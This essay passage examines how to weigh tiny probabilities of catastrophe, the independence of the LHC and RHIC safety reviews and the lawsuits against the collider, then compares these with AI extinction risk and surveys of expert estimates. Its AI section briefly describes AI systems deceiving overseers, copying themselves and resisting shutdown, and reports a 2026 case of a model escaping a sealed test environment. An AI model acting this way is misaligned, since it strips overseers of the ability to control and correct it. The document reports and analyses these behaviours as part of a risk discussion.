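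Another problem is that Posner assessed each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when society faces several possible catastrophes at once. A rule that looks sensible for colliders alone may not be sensible when we apply it to every comparable danger.

Parson also thought the figures didn't address the real dispute. The only obvious way to avoid the strangelet risk was to close or sharply restrict a field of research. Some people regard the search for fundamental knowledge as one of humanity's noblest aims, while others would see restraint as a sign of maturity. Parson doubted that comparing $250 million with $200 million would settle this disagreement. But the calculation had some value, because it led people to ask what the research was worth and who had a right to impose its risks.

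### Pascal's mugging

The threshold formula sets no upper limit on L. As L grows, the threshold approaches zero, and the formula can then rule out an experiment because of even the most far-fetched story about a catastrophe. Philosophers have studied this problem through Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return.

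Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, retells the story with numbers. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one such day and thinks the chance that the mugger is honest is only 10⁻¹⁶. The offer is therefore worth 100 days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

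Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance, however small, can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, explains that this includes disasters as well as rewards, so a fanatic would make significant sacrifices to reduce an already tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible. Kent's limit of 10⁻²² a year seems to move toward fanaticism.

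#### Ways to resist the mugger

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. A cut-off of one in a million would end the collider debate, but it would also allow up to 6,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The cut-off would also be easy to evade. A laboratory whose ten-year programme carried a total risk of two in a million could treat each year as a separate decision, and each year's risk would fall below the cut-off.

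Another response is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, which limits L and keeps the threshold above zero. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, found that if the value of an outcome depends on the sum of everyone's welfare, a theory with such a cap sometimes recommends a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

One can also keep the usual rule and dispute the probabilities. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" answer. The mugger's offer stands out because he is making it, but Pascal might be just as likely to receive a vast reward for refusing, and these possibilities can cancel out. Ord and colleagues' reply to the falling pencil works in much the same way, and both replies are weak when there is a specific reason to expect harm.

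Russell examined whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the real chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ on average. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he overestimates the offer's value and should refuse some offers that look good. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, he underestimates it by a factor of about 5,000 and should accept some that look bad.

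Allowing for error does not reliably justify ignoring tiny probabilities. An extremely low estimate of risk is more likely to be too low than too high, a concern similar to the critique of collider safety reports. People who are bad at judging small probabilities have as much reason to distrust reassuring estimates as frightening ones.

#### The case for letting tiny chances count

Fanaticism, which many people would reject outright, has a strong argument in its favour that *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the continuum argument. If a benefit is guaranteed, it seems reasonable to accept a 1% lower chance of getting it in exchange for making it a thousand times larger. The same trade seems reasonable each time it is repeated. After about 1,400 such trades, the chance of getting anything is below one in a million, although every trade looked like an improvement.

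To avoid that conclusion, we have to refuse at some point to accept a minute drop in probability in exchange for a larger prize, however large. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) calls this an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. It adds that some ways of avoiding fanaticism make a decision depend on distant events that the decision cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

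Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* takes the opposite side. He finds it implausible that we should give up a sure benefit for an action that will almost certainly achieve nothing. He thinks this is reason enough to look for a moderate decision theory, even though expected value is simpler.

Christian Tarsney has argued for a position between the two. His earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), considers giving up an enormous good for a chance of around 10⁻³⁰ of an astronomically larger one. He suggests that most people see taking that chance as rationally permissible but not required. He proposes replacing expected value with a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance for at least one level.

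Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, though the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. He argues that this freedom applies only in sufficiently extreme cases. In real circumstances, any view that respects a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, and so must sometimes give great weight to small probabilities.

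This dispute affects Kent's three limits differently. His first calculation counts only the people alive at the time. It multiplies their number by a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 120 expected deaths, and anyone who dismisses that result has to explain why those deaths matter less when they would all come from one unlikely event. The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is easier to dispute. The limit of 10⁻²² is the easiest, because it depends on both a vast number of possible people and a probability that nobody could hope to verify. On Tarsney's view, a reasonable person might decline to accept it.

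*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a paper on how to compare infinite values, suggests looking for the answer in limits on how much morality can demand of us. This could explain why Pascal may keep his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. It helps a laboratory less, because running a collider imposes a risk on other people, and we usually allow people much less freedom to endanger others than to refuse to make sacrifices for them. But giving up a whole field of research to avoid a 10⁻²² chance of disaster would also be a sacrifice, both for the physicists and for everyone who might have benefited from their findings.

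## Who judged the risk and who could have stopped the machine

A limit on acceptable risk matters only if someone who can stop the project applies it. Brookhaven and CERN chose the physicists who assessed the labs' colliders, and the governments that paid for the colliders relied on those assessments. Opponents asked courts to stop the LHC, but judges rejected every request, usually without considering the physics.

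### The reviewers and their ties to the laboratories

CERN had its 2008 safety report checked before releasing it. The President of the CERN Council, where the member states are represented, asked CERN's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion, according to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The committee normally advises the Council on the scientific merit of CERN's research. The table shows who wrote this opinion and the three earlier reviews, along with the ties Johnson found.

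| Review | Who asked for it | Authors | Ties to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC panel, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss, Wilczek | University professors, some of whom planned to work on RHIC |
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Blaizot, Iliopoulos, Madsen, Ross, Sonderegger, Specht | One of the six worked at CERN |
| LSAG, 2008 | CERN's management | Ellis, Giudice, Mangano, Tkachev, Wiedemann | All five came from CERN's theory division |
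| Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | President of the CERN Council | Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza, 't Hooft, Webber, Zwirner | A panel of CERN's own advisory committee |

Johnson writes that three of the four RHIC reviewers were experimental physicists who planned to use the machine and later did. Jaffe and Wilczek are theorists, so this is wrong about at least one of the three. The three CERN theorists who wrote the other RHIC study had a less direct interest in the outcome. A finding against RHIC would have raised the same doubts about their own laboratory's machine, the LHC, which would also collide heavy nuclei.

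CERN described the 2003 group as independent even though one member worked there, but it never described LSAG that way. Giddings, who wrote the main black hole paper with Mangano, had no post at CERN at the time, but CERN had approved him in 2006 for a visiting position, which he held in 2009. Johnson counts him as affiliated with CERN, which seems a little harsh. Giddings also had a personal reason to study the question, since his 2001 forecast had helped start the controversy.

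A bigger weakness is that the 2008 documents depended on each other. Mangano co-wrote the paper on black holes and belonged to the group that relied on it. The Scientific Policy Committee then based its opinion on that paper and the group's report. Its five panel members had written neither, so they could take a fresh look, but the three favourable documents were not three independent assessments. CERN also kept the paper and the report private until the committee had approved them, which left outside critics less than three months before the first beams circulated.

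### From insignificant to impossible

Johnson accused CERN of stating its safety conclusion with more certainty at each level of its hierarchy. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at the LHC. Ellis and colleagues, drawing on their work, wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger". The CERN Scientific Policy Committee then described the evidence as "excluding any possibility" of danger.

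The three phrases do appear in the three documents, but the pattern is less neat than Johnson suggests. The language was close to absolute from the start. In 1999 the RHIC panel called its disaster scenarios "firmly excluded", and the 2003 report said that black holes posed no "conceivable risk". The order also depends on which sentences one picks. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no basis for concerns" about black holes, and the committee used almost the same words in its last sentence, finding "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

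It is easier to show that caveats were lost. Giddings and Mangano warned that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays in every scenario. Ellis and colleagues, in their general discussion of cosmic rays, treated the Earth's survival of natural collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes as reassuring in itself. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee called any threat to the Earth "irreconcilable" with the survival of the Earth, the Sun and other bodies. It also called the astronomical evidence "irrefutable", where Giddings and Mangano had called it "solid", and described the whole argument as a "safety proof".

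Johnson goes too far when he says the committee misrepresented Giddings and Mangano by citing the Sun. Giddings and Mangano did rely on the Sun for electrically charged black holes. The committee also kept some of their caveats. It said the argument from white dwarfs would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders, and the argument from neutron stars depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that physicists had yet to confirm.

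Still, the shortest and most official document expressed the most confidence, and it was written for the Council, which had the power to act on it. Its conclusion called the evidence irrefutable but did not mention that the case for safety in some scenarios depended on eight stars.

### A revised review and an unrevised decision

The RHIC reviewers became more cautious, but the decision to run the machine did not change. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version of the panel's review, before the panel withdrew its remarks about comfortable risk bounds. As far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek a new authorisation based on the revised text or try to draw press and public attention to the changes. He thought it should have done both.

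Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific response. He also allowed that it might be defensible for the panel to rely on theory, but the laboratory had originally made a different case in public. A government that had approved RHIC because of the bounds might have wanted to reconsider. Nobody asked it to, though it might well have reached the same decision.

More broadly, Kent objected that physicists and administrators had decided how much risk was acceptable, though they had no special expertise in that question and might not share the public's view of it. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Research on whether the experiment met those limits would then start well in advance and involve experts with no stake in the result.

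### The case for leaving it to physicists

There is a good argument for the way CERN ran its reviews, since only some physicists could check the calculations. John Ellis, a member of LSAG, told colleagues in August 2008 that the paper by Giddings and Mangano might be too hard for well-educated physicists who had not trained in particle physics. LSAG wrote its report partly to explain the paper to them. A panel of outsiders would have been more independent but would have had to take much of the physics on trust.

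The safety papers were public by the summer of 2008, so anyone could criticize them. Plaga did so within seven weeks, and Giddings and Mangano replied 19 days later. Physicists had also published doubts about the premises of the safety case, as Unruh and Schützhold did about Hawking radiation.

Johnson lists the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics among the outside bodies that endorsed the conclusion. KET, a committee that represents Germany's particle physicists, rejected Otto Rössler's warnings in *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008) and ruled out any possibility that the LHC would make black holes that swallow the Earth.

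These endorsements show that others shared CERN's view. They are weaker evidence that nothing had been overlooked, because an organisation can endorse a report without repeating its calculations. Most of the endorsers also belonged to a field that badly wanted the machine. Nearly 9,000 physicists around the world were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN claimed that half of all particle physicists came there for their research. A reviewer with the right expertise and no stake in the outcome would therefore have been hard to find.

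### Who had the power to stop it

The CERN Council could have stopped the LHC. Each of the 20 member states had one vote, and a simple majority decided most questions. In 1993 the US Congress had cancelled another collider, the planned 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, after spending $2 billion on it. That decision had nothing to do with safety, but it left particle physicists with a lasting fear of losing their machines. Mangano told a conference at Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

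If he was right, the governments did not simply do what the laboratory wanted. But they had no separate source of advice on whether the collider was safe. The Council got its opinion from CERN's own committee, and no international regulator set safety standards for accelerators. Citizens who disagreed with the Council could try to persuade their governments or go to court.

### What the courts decided

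CERN was nearly impossible to sue in Europe. Its treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts, and a Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 for that reason. The treaties require CERN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had tried this, and suspected it would have been pointless because CERN would have controlled the process.

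#### Hawaii

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had brought a similar suit over RHIC in 1999, filed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* without a lawyer. They asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the LHC under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal projects. Even if they had won on that ground, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote an environmental impact statement.

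Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the American contribution to the LHC did not make it the kind of federal project that the law covers. She did not decide whether the collider was safe. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in the political process.

In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Wagner's lawsuit because he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The court found that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough, and that the US government did not control the collider. The appeals judges also ruled without weighing the competing physics.

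#### Strasbourg

In August 2008 opponents of the collider filed a case against Austria, one of CERN's member states, at the European Court of Human Rights and asked for an interim order to stop the collider's start-up. The court refused in a short email. According to Johnson it gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether any judge considered the science.

#### Germany

A German woman living in Zurich avoided CERN's immunity by suing her own government. She asked the courts to make Germany use its powers as a CERN member state to keep the LHC at energies that older accelerators had already reached, arguing that the Earth might otherwise have less than five years left. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused in 2008, holding that the danger was not likely enough and that the government had assessed it properly.

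In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take up her complaint, ruling it inadmissible because she had not adequately explained how the earlier decisions could have violated her right to life. The court did accept that she need not wait for a full trial, since the LHC would reach the energy she feared before a trial could end.

The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that scientists must be able to practically rule out an apocalyptic disaster. If scientists are discussing a coherent way for one to happen, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the activity itself, it must hold back. But the judges also held that citizens have to accept the uncertainty that remains once reasonable doubts are settled,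 because no technological society can remove it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court left it to the government to decide whether the LHC met this standard. Courts could check whether the government had assessed the risk responsibly, but could not settle a scientific controversy. The judges noted that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, while most experts considered those models refuted. They reasoned that research in nuclear physics would be impossible if an unrefuted theory were enough to stop an experiment.

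This leaves a gap between the standard and how the court applied it. The judges relied on the government, which relied on the prevailing scientific view, so nobody in the chain separately considered the chance that the experts were wrong. The court treated that possibility as a residual risk that everyone must bear. Ord and colleagues had argued that, for a danger like this, it may account for most of the risk.

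The court was right to ask for more than a possibility of error, because every experiment has one. A complaint based on Plaga's unanswered point about very light black holes might have been harder to dismiss than one that resembled Rössler's forecast.

The woman later returned to the higher administrative court in Münster and lost again. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* quotes the judges as finding "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". Of all the rulings, this came closest to judging the science. But the court found only that she had offered nothing to undermine the reports, which is easier to find than that their calculations were correct.

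### Judging the experts instead of the physics

Johnson thought courts should be able to do better. He pointed to a 1946 US case in which a railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill someone only if it happened as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". American judges can therefore forbid an activity as dangerous even when an accident is unlikely.

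The harder problem is assessing the danger. Under one common American test, a court can order a temporary halt if the case raises "serious questions" and the plaintiff would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendant would from an order. A plaintiff who fears the end of the world always meets the second condition, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have as little as ten days to prepare and could not check the physics. Expert witnesses would not help much, because experts on both sides would have a personal stake, either their careers or their lives.

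Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine how far they can trust the experts. They would ask whether the underlying theory might be flawed, whether the scientists might have misapplied it, whether group psychology might have led them to neglect a danger, and whether they had a stake in the answer. A court could question CERN's physicists under oath and order CERN to hand over documents.

He tests a theory by how old it is and how quickly it is changing. The LHC did badly by that measure because the main argument about black holes had changed twice in nine years. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". But scientists can do worse on this test by responding to criticism. If CERN had ignored the doubts about Hawking radiation, its argument would have been more stable, but its case for safety would have been worse.

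A court would judge the quality of the work by the number of assumptions, the length of the argument and the reliability of the data. Johnson noticed that for five of the eight white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano cited only one source, a paper from 2007, so if that paper was wrong, only three stars would remain as evidence. The astronomers who measured the stars also did not know that anyone would use their results to decide whether a machine might destroy the Earth. A judge could make such useful observations without advanced physics, but would need some physics to decide how much they matter.

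The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is an example of how group psychology can affect judgments of risk. Investigators concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" that damaged the shuttle's heat shield. Physicists can also see what they expect. In one search for free quarks, the results matched the predicted charges until the researchers hid the true values from themselves during the analysis.

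Johnson's evidence about CERN is weaker. In his August 2008 talk, Ellis asked audience members to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. He also called opponents "nuts". These remarks show some contempt for critics, but one joke hardly proves that CERN's physicists were afraid to disagree. Specialists in most fields know each other, share assumptions and distrust outsiders, so a court that looked for these signs would find them almost everywhere.

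The evidence of bias is stronger. Johnson asked readers to imagine a drug company that declared its own product safe on the word of five employees, who had relied on a paper co-written by a colleague and a scientist due to take up a visiting post there. Drug companies do test their own products, but a regulator then examines the results, and CERN had no equivalent. Defenders of the LHC often answered that physicists love their children too. That rules out a deliberate gamble with high odds of disaster, but someone who stands to gain from an experiment may still accept a small risk that others would refuse. As evidence, Johnson cited the RHIC panel, which early on described its weakest bound as comfortable.

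Even a perfect investigation of the experts could show only that their argument was more likely to be wrong than they thought, not how likely a disaster would be if the argument was wrong. The judge would have to go back to the physics to estimate that.

Johnson did not say whether a court should have stopped the LHC, though at first look he found the evidence "unpromising for CERN". MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* quotes him as saying that he did not want to shut the collider down and that his argument was "one of law". He also recognised the danger that cranks could halt any project too complicated for a judge to understand. His tests reduce that danger only if judges can tell an ordinary weakness from a disqualifying one, and he gave them no clear threshold for doing so.

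Arvidsson's doctoral thesis in law, *Safeguarding the Far Future* (2023), developed the approach into a general way of reviewing technologies that might end humanity. A reviewer would look for similar defects and ask whether the risk assessment was currently as reliable as it should be, without estimating the probability of disaster or choosing between scientific theories. Besides courts, Arvidsson considered giving this task to a new international agency or an existing organisation. A finding that the assessment fell short would not automatically lead to a ban.

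A permanent agency would answer some of the objections to Johnson. It could build up expertise that a judge with ten days could not, and it could ask for better research instead of choosing between permission and prohibition. But it could not set probability aside entirely, because how reliable an assessment should be depends on how plausible the danger is. The agency would need some view of that, if only to decide which projects to examine.

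### Red and blue teams

Calogero proposed that a blue team assess the risk and a red team argue that the experiment is dangerous, which would bring the physics back into the review. He made the proposal after private discussions about RHIC in which many physicists, some of them friends, seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about complete objectivity. He thanked several colleagues for their help without naming them, so that nobody would associate them with his views.

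A red team would help ensure that qualified people look for flaws in a safety paper, which publication alone does not do. Johnson pointed out that few people had both the training and the incentive to look for flaws in Giddings and Mangano's long paper. Plaga did so privately, outside his job as a German civil servant. Giddings and Mangano replied to his main scenario but not to his point about lighter black holes, and he had no way to make them answer it. An official red team could have insisted on a reply before the machine started. It would also have made criticism a respectable job, which might have protected its members' careers.

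The members would still have to come from the same small field, and some might hold back against colleagues they hoped to work with later. Others might exaggerate weak objections because their task was to find danger. Someone would then have to decide between the teams. Lawyers have long known this difficulty with opposing experts, and an American law journal complained in 1872 that hearing both sides "ends only in utter darkness". The CERN Council could have judged between the teams, but its delegates would have had much the same difficulty as a court. They would at least have seen the strongest objections and the replies, instead of a single opinion that found no basis for concern.

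Calogero wanted the teams to start early, but CERN's Council approved the LHC in December 1994 and the first safety report followed only in 2003. LSAG reported less than three months before the first beams, when the machine had already cost billions and thousands of careers depended on it. A single early review would not have been enough either. Physicists did not expect microscopic black holes at the LHC until the papers of 2001, so a red team in 1994 would have had little reason to study them and would have had to keep working while CERN built the machine.

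## How far AI resembles the collider case

People who write about AI risk have drawn opposite lessons from the LHC. Some consider the fears about the collider groundless and conclude that alarm about AI deserves similar doubt. Others stress that before starting the collider, physicists answered the question of whether it could destroy the world, and they want AI developers to do the same. The two situations may also differ too much to support either lesson.

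### The collider as a false alarm

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology think tank, told senators that worries about researchers playing God with AI "draw close parallels" to earlier worries about particle accelerators. Omaar pointed out that the LHC had made no dangerous black hole, and thought halting physics research for fear of a disaster would have been misguided. But because experts disagree about AI and policymakers cannot tell who is right, Omaar also proposed an institute to watch for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and prepare a response.

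This comparison relies on the collider having run without disaster, but that is weak evidence that the fear was groundless. The survival of dense stars struck by cosmic rays is much better evidence, though it has no bearing on AI.

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, makes the argument without using the collider as an example. He compares the current alarm about AI with a century of failed prophecies, including a political scientist's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. That prophecy has failed so far, but a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe is a different kind of claim, because even if it is right, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't happen.

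Miron argues in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that predictions of catastrophe overestimate harm and underestimate how well people adapt. Only two of his six historical examples fit this claim: a 1946 warning that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment. The other four are predictions that underestimated home computers, the internet and the iPhone, and they are a reason to take new technology more seriously.

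### The collider as a standard to meet

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben opens with the LHC and asks how large a chance of destroying humanity must be to outweigh an activity's benefits. Max Tegmark, who had co-written the paper on survivorship and accelerator disasters, used an older precedent, the atomic bomb. In 2025 he urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he himself put at 90%. "They have to calculate the percentage," PC Gamer quotes him as saying. He called this chance the "Compton constant", according to the news report archived in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

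AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, written in late 2023, compares the bomb, RHIC and AI with two other cases. Every limit on extinction risk it found that scientists had proposed for any of these projects was below the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe from AI. Most were lower by many orders of magnitude.

The precedent is weaker than this use suggests, because no regulator forced the laboratories to respond to safety concerns, and they chose their own reviewers. Arvidsson would make such reviews a legal check on whether a risk assessment is reliable. Because that check does not require a probability of disaster, it may suit AI better than Tegmark's demand, which depends on someone knowing how to calculate one.

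### Natural evidence and settled theory

AI Impacts also gives the main reason to doubt both lessons, which is that AI researchers, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven, have "no agreed-upon method for calculating the amount of extinction risk". They lack a strong theory of intelligence, and nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

Physicists assessing the LHC had both theory and a record of similar natural collisions, and CERN's *Safety of the LHC* presents that record as its central reassurance. The more such events we have survived, the tighter the bound we can put on the risk. Superintelligence has no similar natural events, so our survival gives us no information about its danger. People have used existing AI systems billions of times without a global catastrophe, but those systems are less capable than the ones that cause most concern. Relying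 on their record is like inferring the LHC's safety from the record of weaker colliders.

Research on recombinant DNA may be a closer parallel to AI than the collider is. In 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they might create dangerous germs. Biologists complied, although they disagreed about the risk and had no theory that could settle it. A conference the next year allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines, which were later relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks, but that it had no data and had been sensible to choose caution.

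### How the catastrophe would happen

Critics of the colliders named particular objects and described what each would do, so physicists could challenge each scenario step by step. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" from AI covers several different paths. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. AI might also improve AI faster than anyone could understand or contain.

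This breadth makes the danger harder to rule out, because blocking one path leaves the others open. It also makes any single probability harder to justify. But researchers have seen some early steps of the AI scenarios, whereas nobody has ever seen a strangelet. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

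*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) gives a less alarming account of that incident, from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. By her account, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. If she is right, the incident is good evidence that containment can fail through carelessness, but weak evidence that an AI system could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

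Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction. For extinction to follow, dangerous capabilities would have to appear, someone would have to deploy them, safeguards would have to fail, and the result would have to kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can mislead, because the same unknown fact may affect several of them. The collider arguments had this problem too, but physicists could test some of the shared assumptions against measurements.

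### Gradual progress and the off switch

AI developers see small failures and can learn from each one if progress stays gradual, whereas the feared collider disasters had no smaller versions that could have served as a warning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long expected AI to develop this way. TechSpot quotes him comparing human-level AI to turbojets, which nobody had invented in 1930 and which engineers eventually made very safe. He thought an AI as capable as a rat's brain would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

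Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, worries about a faster transition. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.) He considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, but he is concerned about superintelligence arising when AI systems build more capable successors. Small failures in today's models might then reveal little about the superintelligent system. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

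An off switch also works differently in the two cases. Turning off the LHC would have prevented further collisions, but it could not have removed a black hole already growing inside the Earth. Turning off a data centre stops the AI running there, but that doesn't help if the system has copied itself elsewhere, or if the operators don't notice the problem in time, as seems to have happened at OpenAI.

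### Rival builders and larger benefits

No other laboratory could have started an LHC if CERN had waited. The CERN Council could have voted to stop the project, and a delay would mainly have meant later results. Many organizations are building AI, however. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes a dilemma in which companies either slow down and fall behind or press ahead and risk losing control. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on human extinction from AI, argues that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or country would destroy the world instead, so only a globally coordinated halt would work.

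Competition weakens the case for one company stopping alone, but it does nothing to make the technology safer. It can also raise the total risk. If five developers each ran an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The possible benefits of AI are larger as well. Johnson recounts that physicists hoped the LHC would reveal the Higgs boson and perhaps dark matter, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease within about a decade. Ball reports that drug developers find this forecast hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known advocates of halting AI, once defended risky science in *Should We Ban Physics?*. Radiation killed Marie Curie but has since saved many cancer patients, and he thought that banning dangerous experiments would above all mean losing physics itself.

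Large benefits raise the danger threshold, the highest risk worth taking. Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. Under the threshold formula, the answers would have to be worth about 163 million lives to justify that risk. Benefits would have to be worth nearly 900 million lives to justify a 10% risk, even without counting future generations.

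### What experts estimate

The best-known survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers and used several versions of the question. It is one of four that Katja Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version and compares them with the answers of an audience at Harvard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts. Participants in such studies usually see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites forecasts from Metaculus, a public prediction website. Researchers have also asked AI systems, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes.

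| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Much the same, but for AI development that continues "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 272 international experts, 2026 | Catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
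| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same question as the AI researchers | Median 10% |

These answers estimate different quantities. The experts in the Delphi study considered harms far smaller than extinction, including financial losses without any deaths. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The 241 language models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers provide far less evidence than 241 independent opinions would. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported that professional "superforecasters", who have good forecasting records, were more optimistic than AI experts, though nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

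Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field like LeCun, at 20%. Some of the spread arises because people define the risk differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The same list puts Christiano at 46%, while AI Impacts puts his estimate of extinction at 10% to 20%.

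Hubinger's estimate attracted the most attention in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly supported him and wrote of human extinction, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led issue #81 with the resignation. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

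### What doubt does to an estimate of 10%

As Ord and colleagues said, the possibility of a flawed argument matters little when the stated risk is already around 10%. The table applies their two-term formula to three stated risks. The low end of each range is the result if disaster is impossible when the argument fails, and the high end is the result if disaster is certain when it fails.

| Stated risk | Overall risk if the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing | Overall risk if it has a 1 in 2 chance of failing |
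|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion to 0.1% | 1 in 2 billion to 50% |
| 0.01% | about 0.01% to 0.11% | 0.005% to 50% |
| 10% | 9.99% to 10.09% | 5% to 55% |

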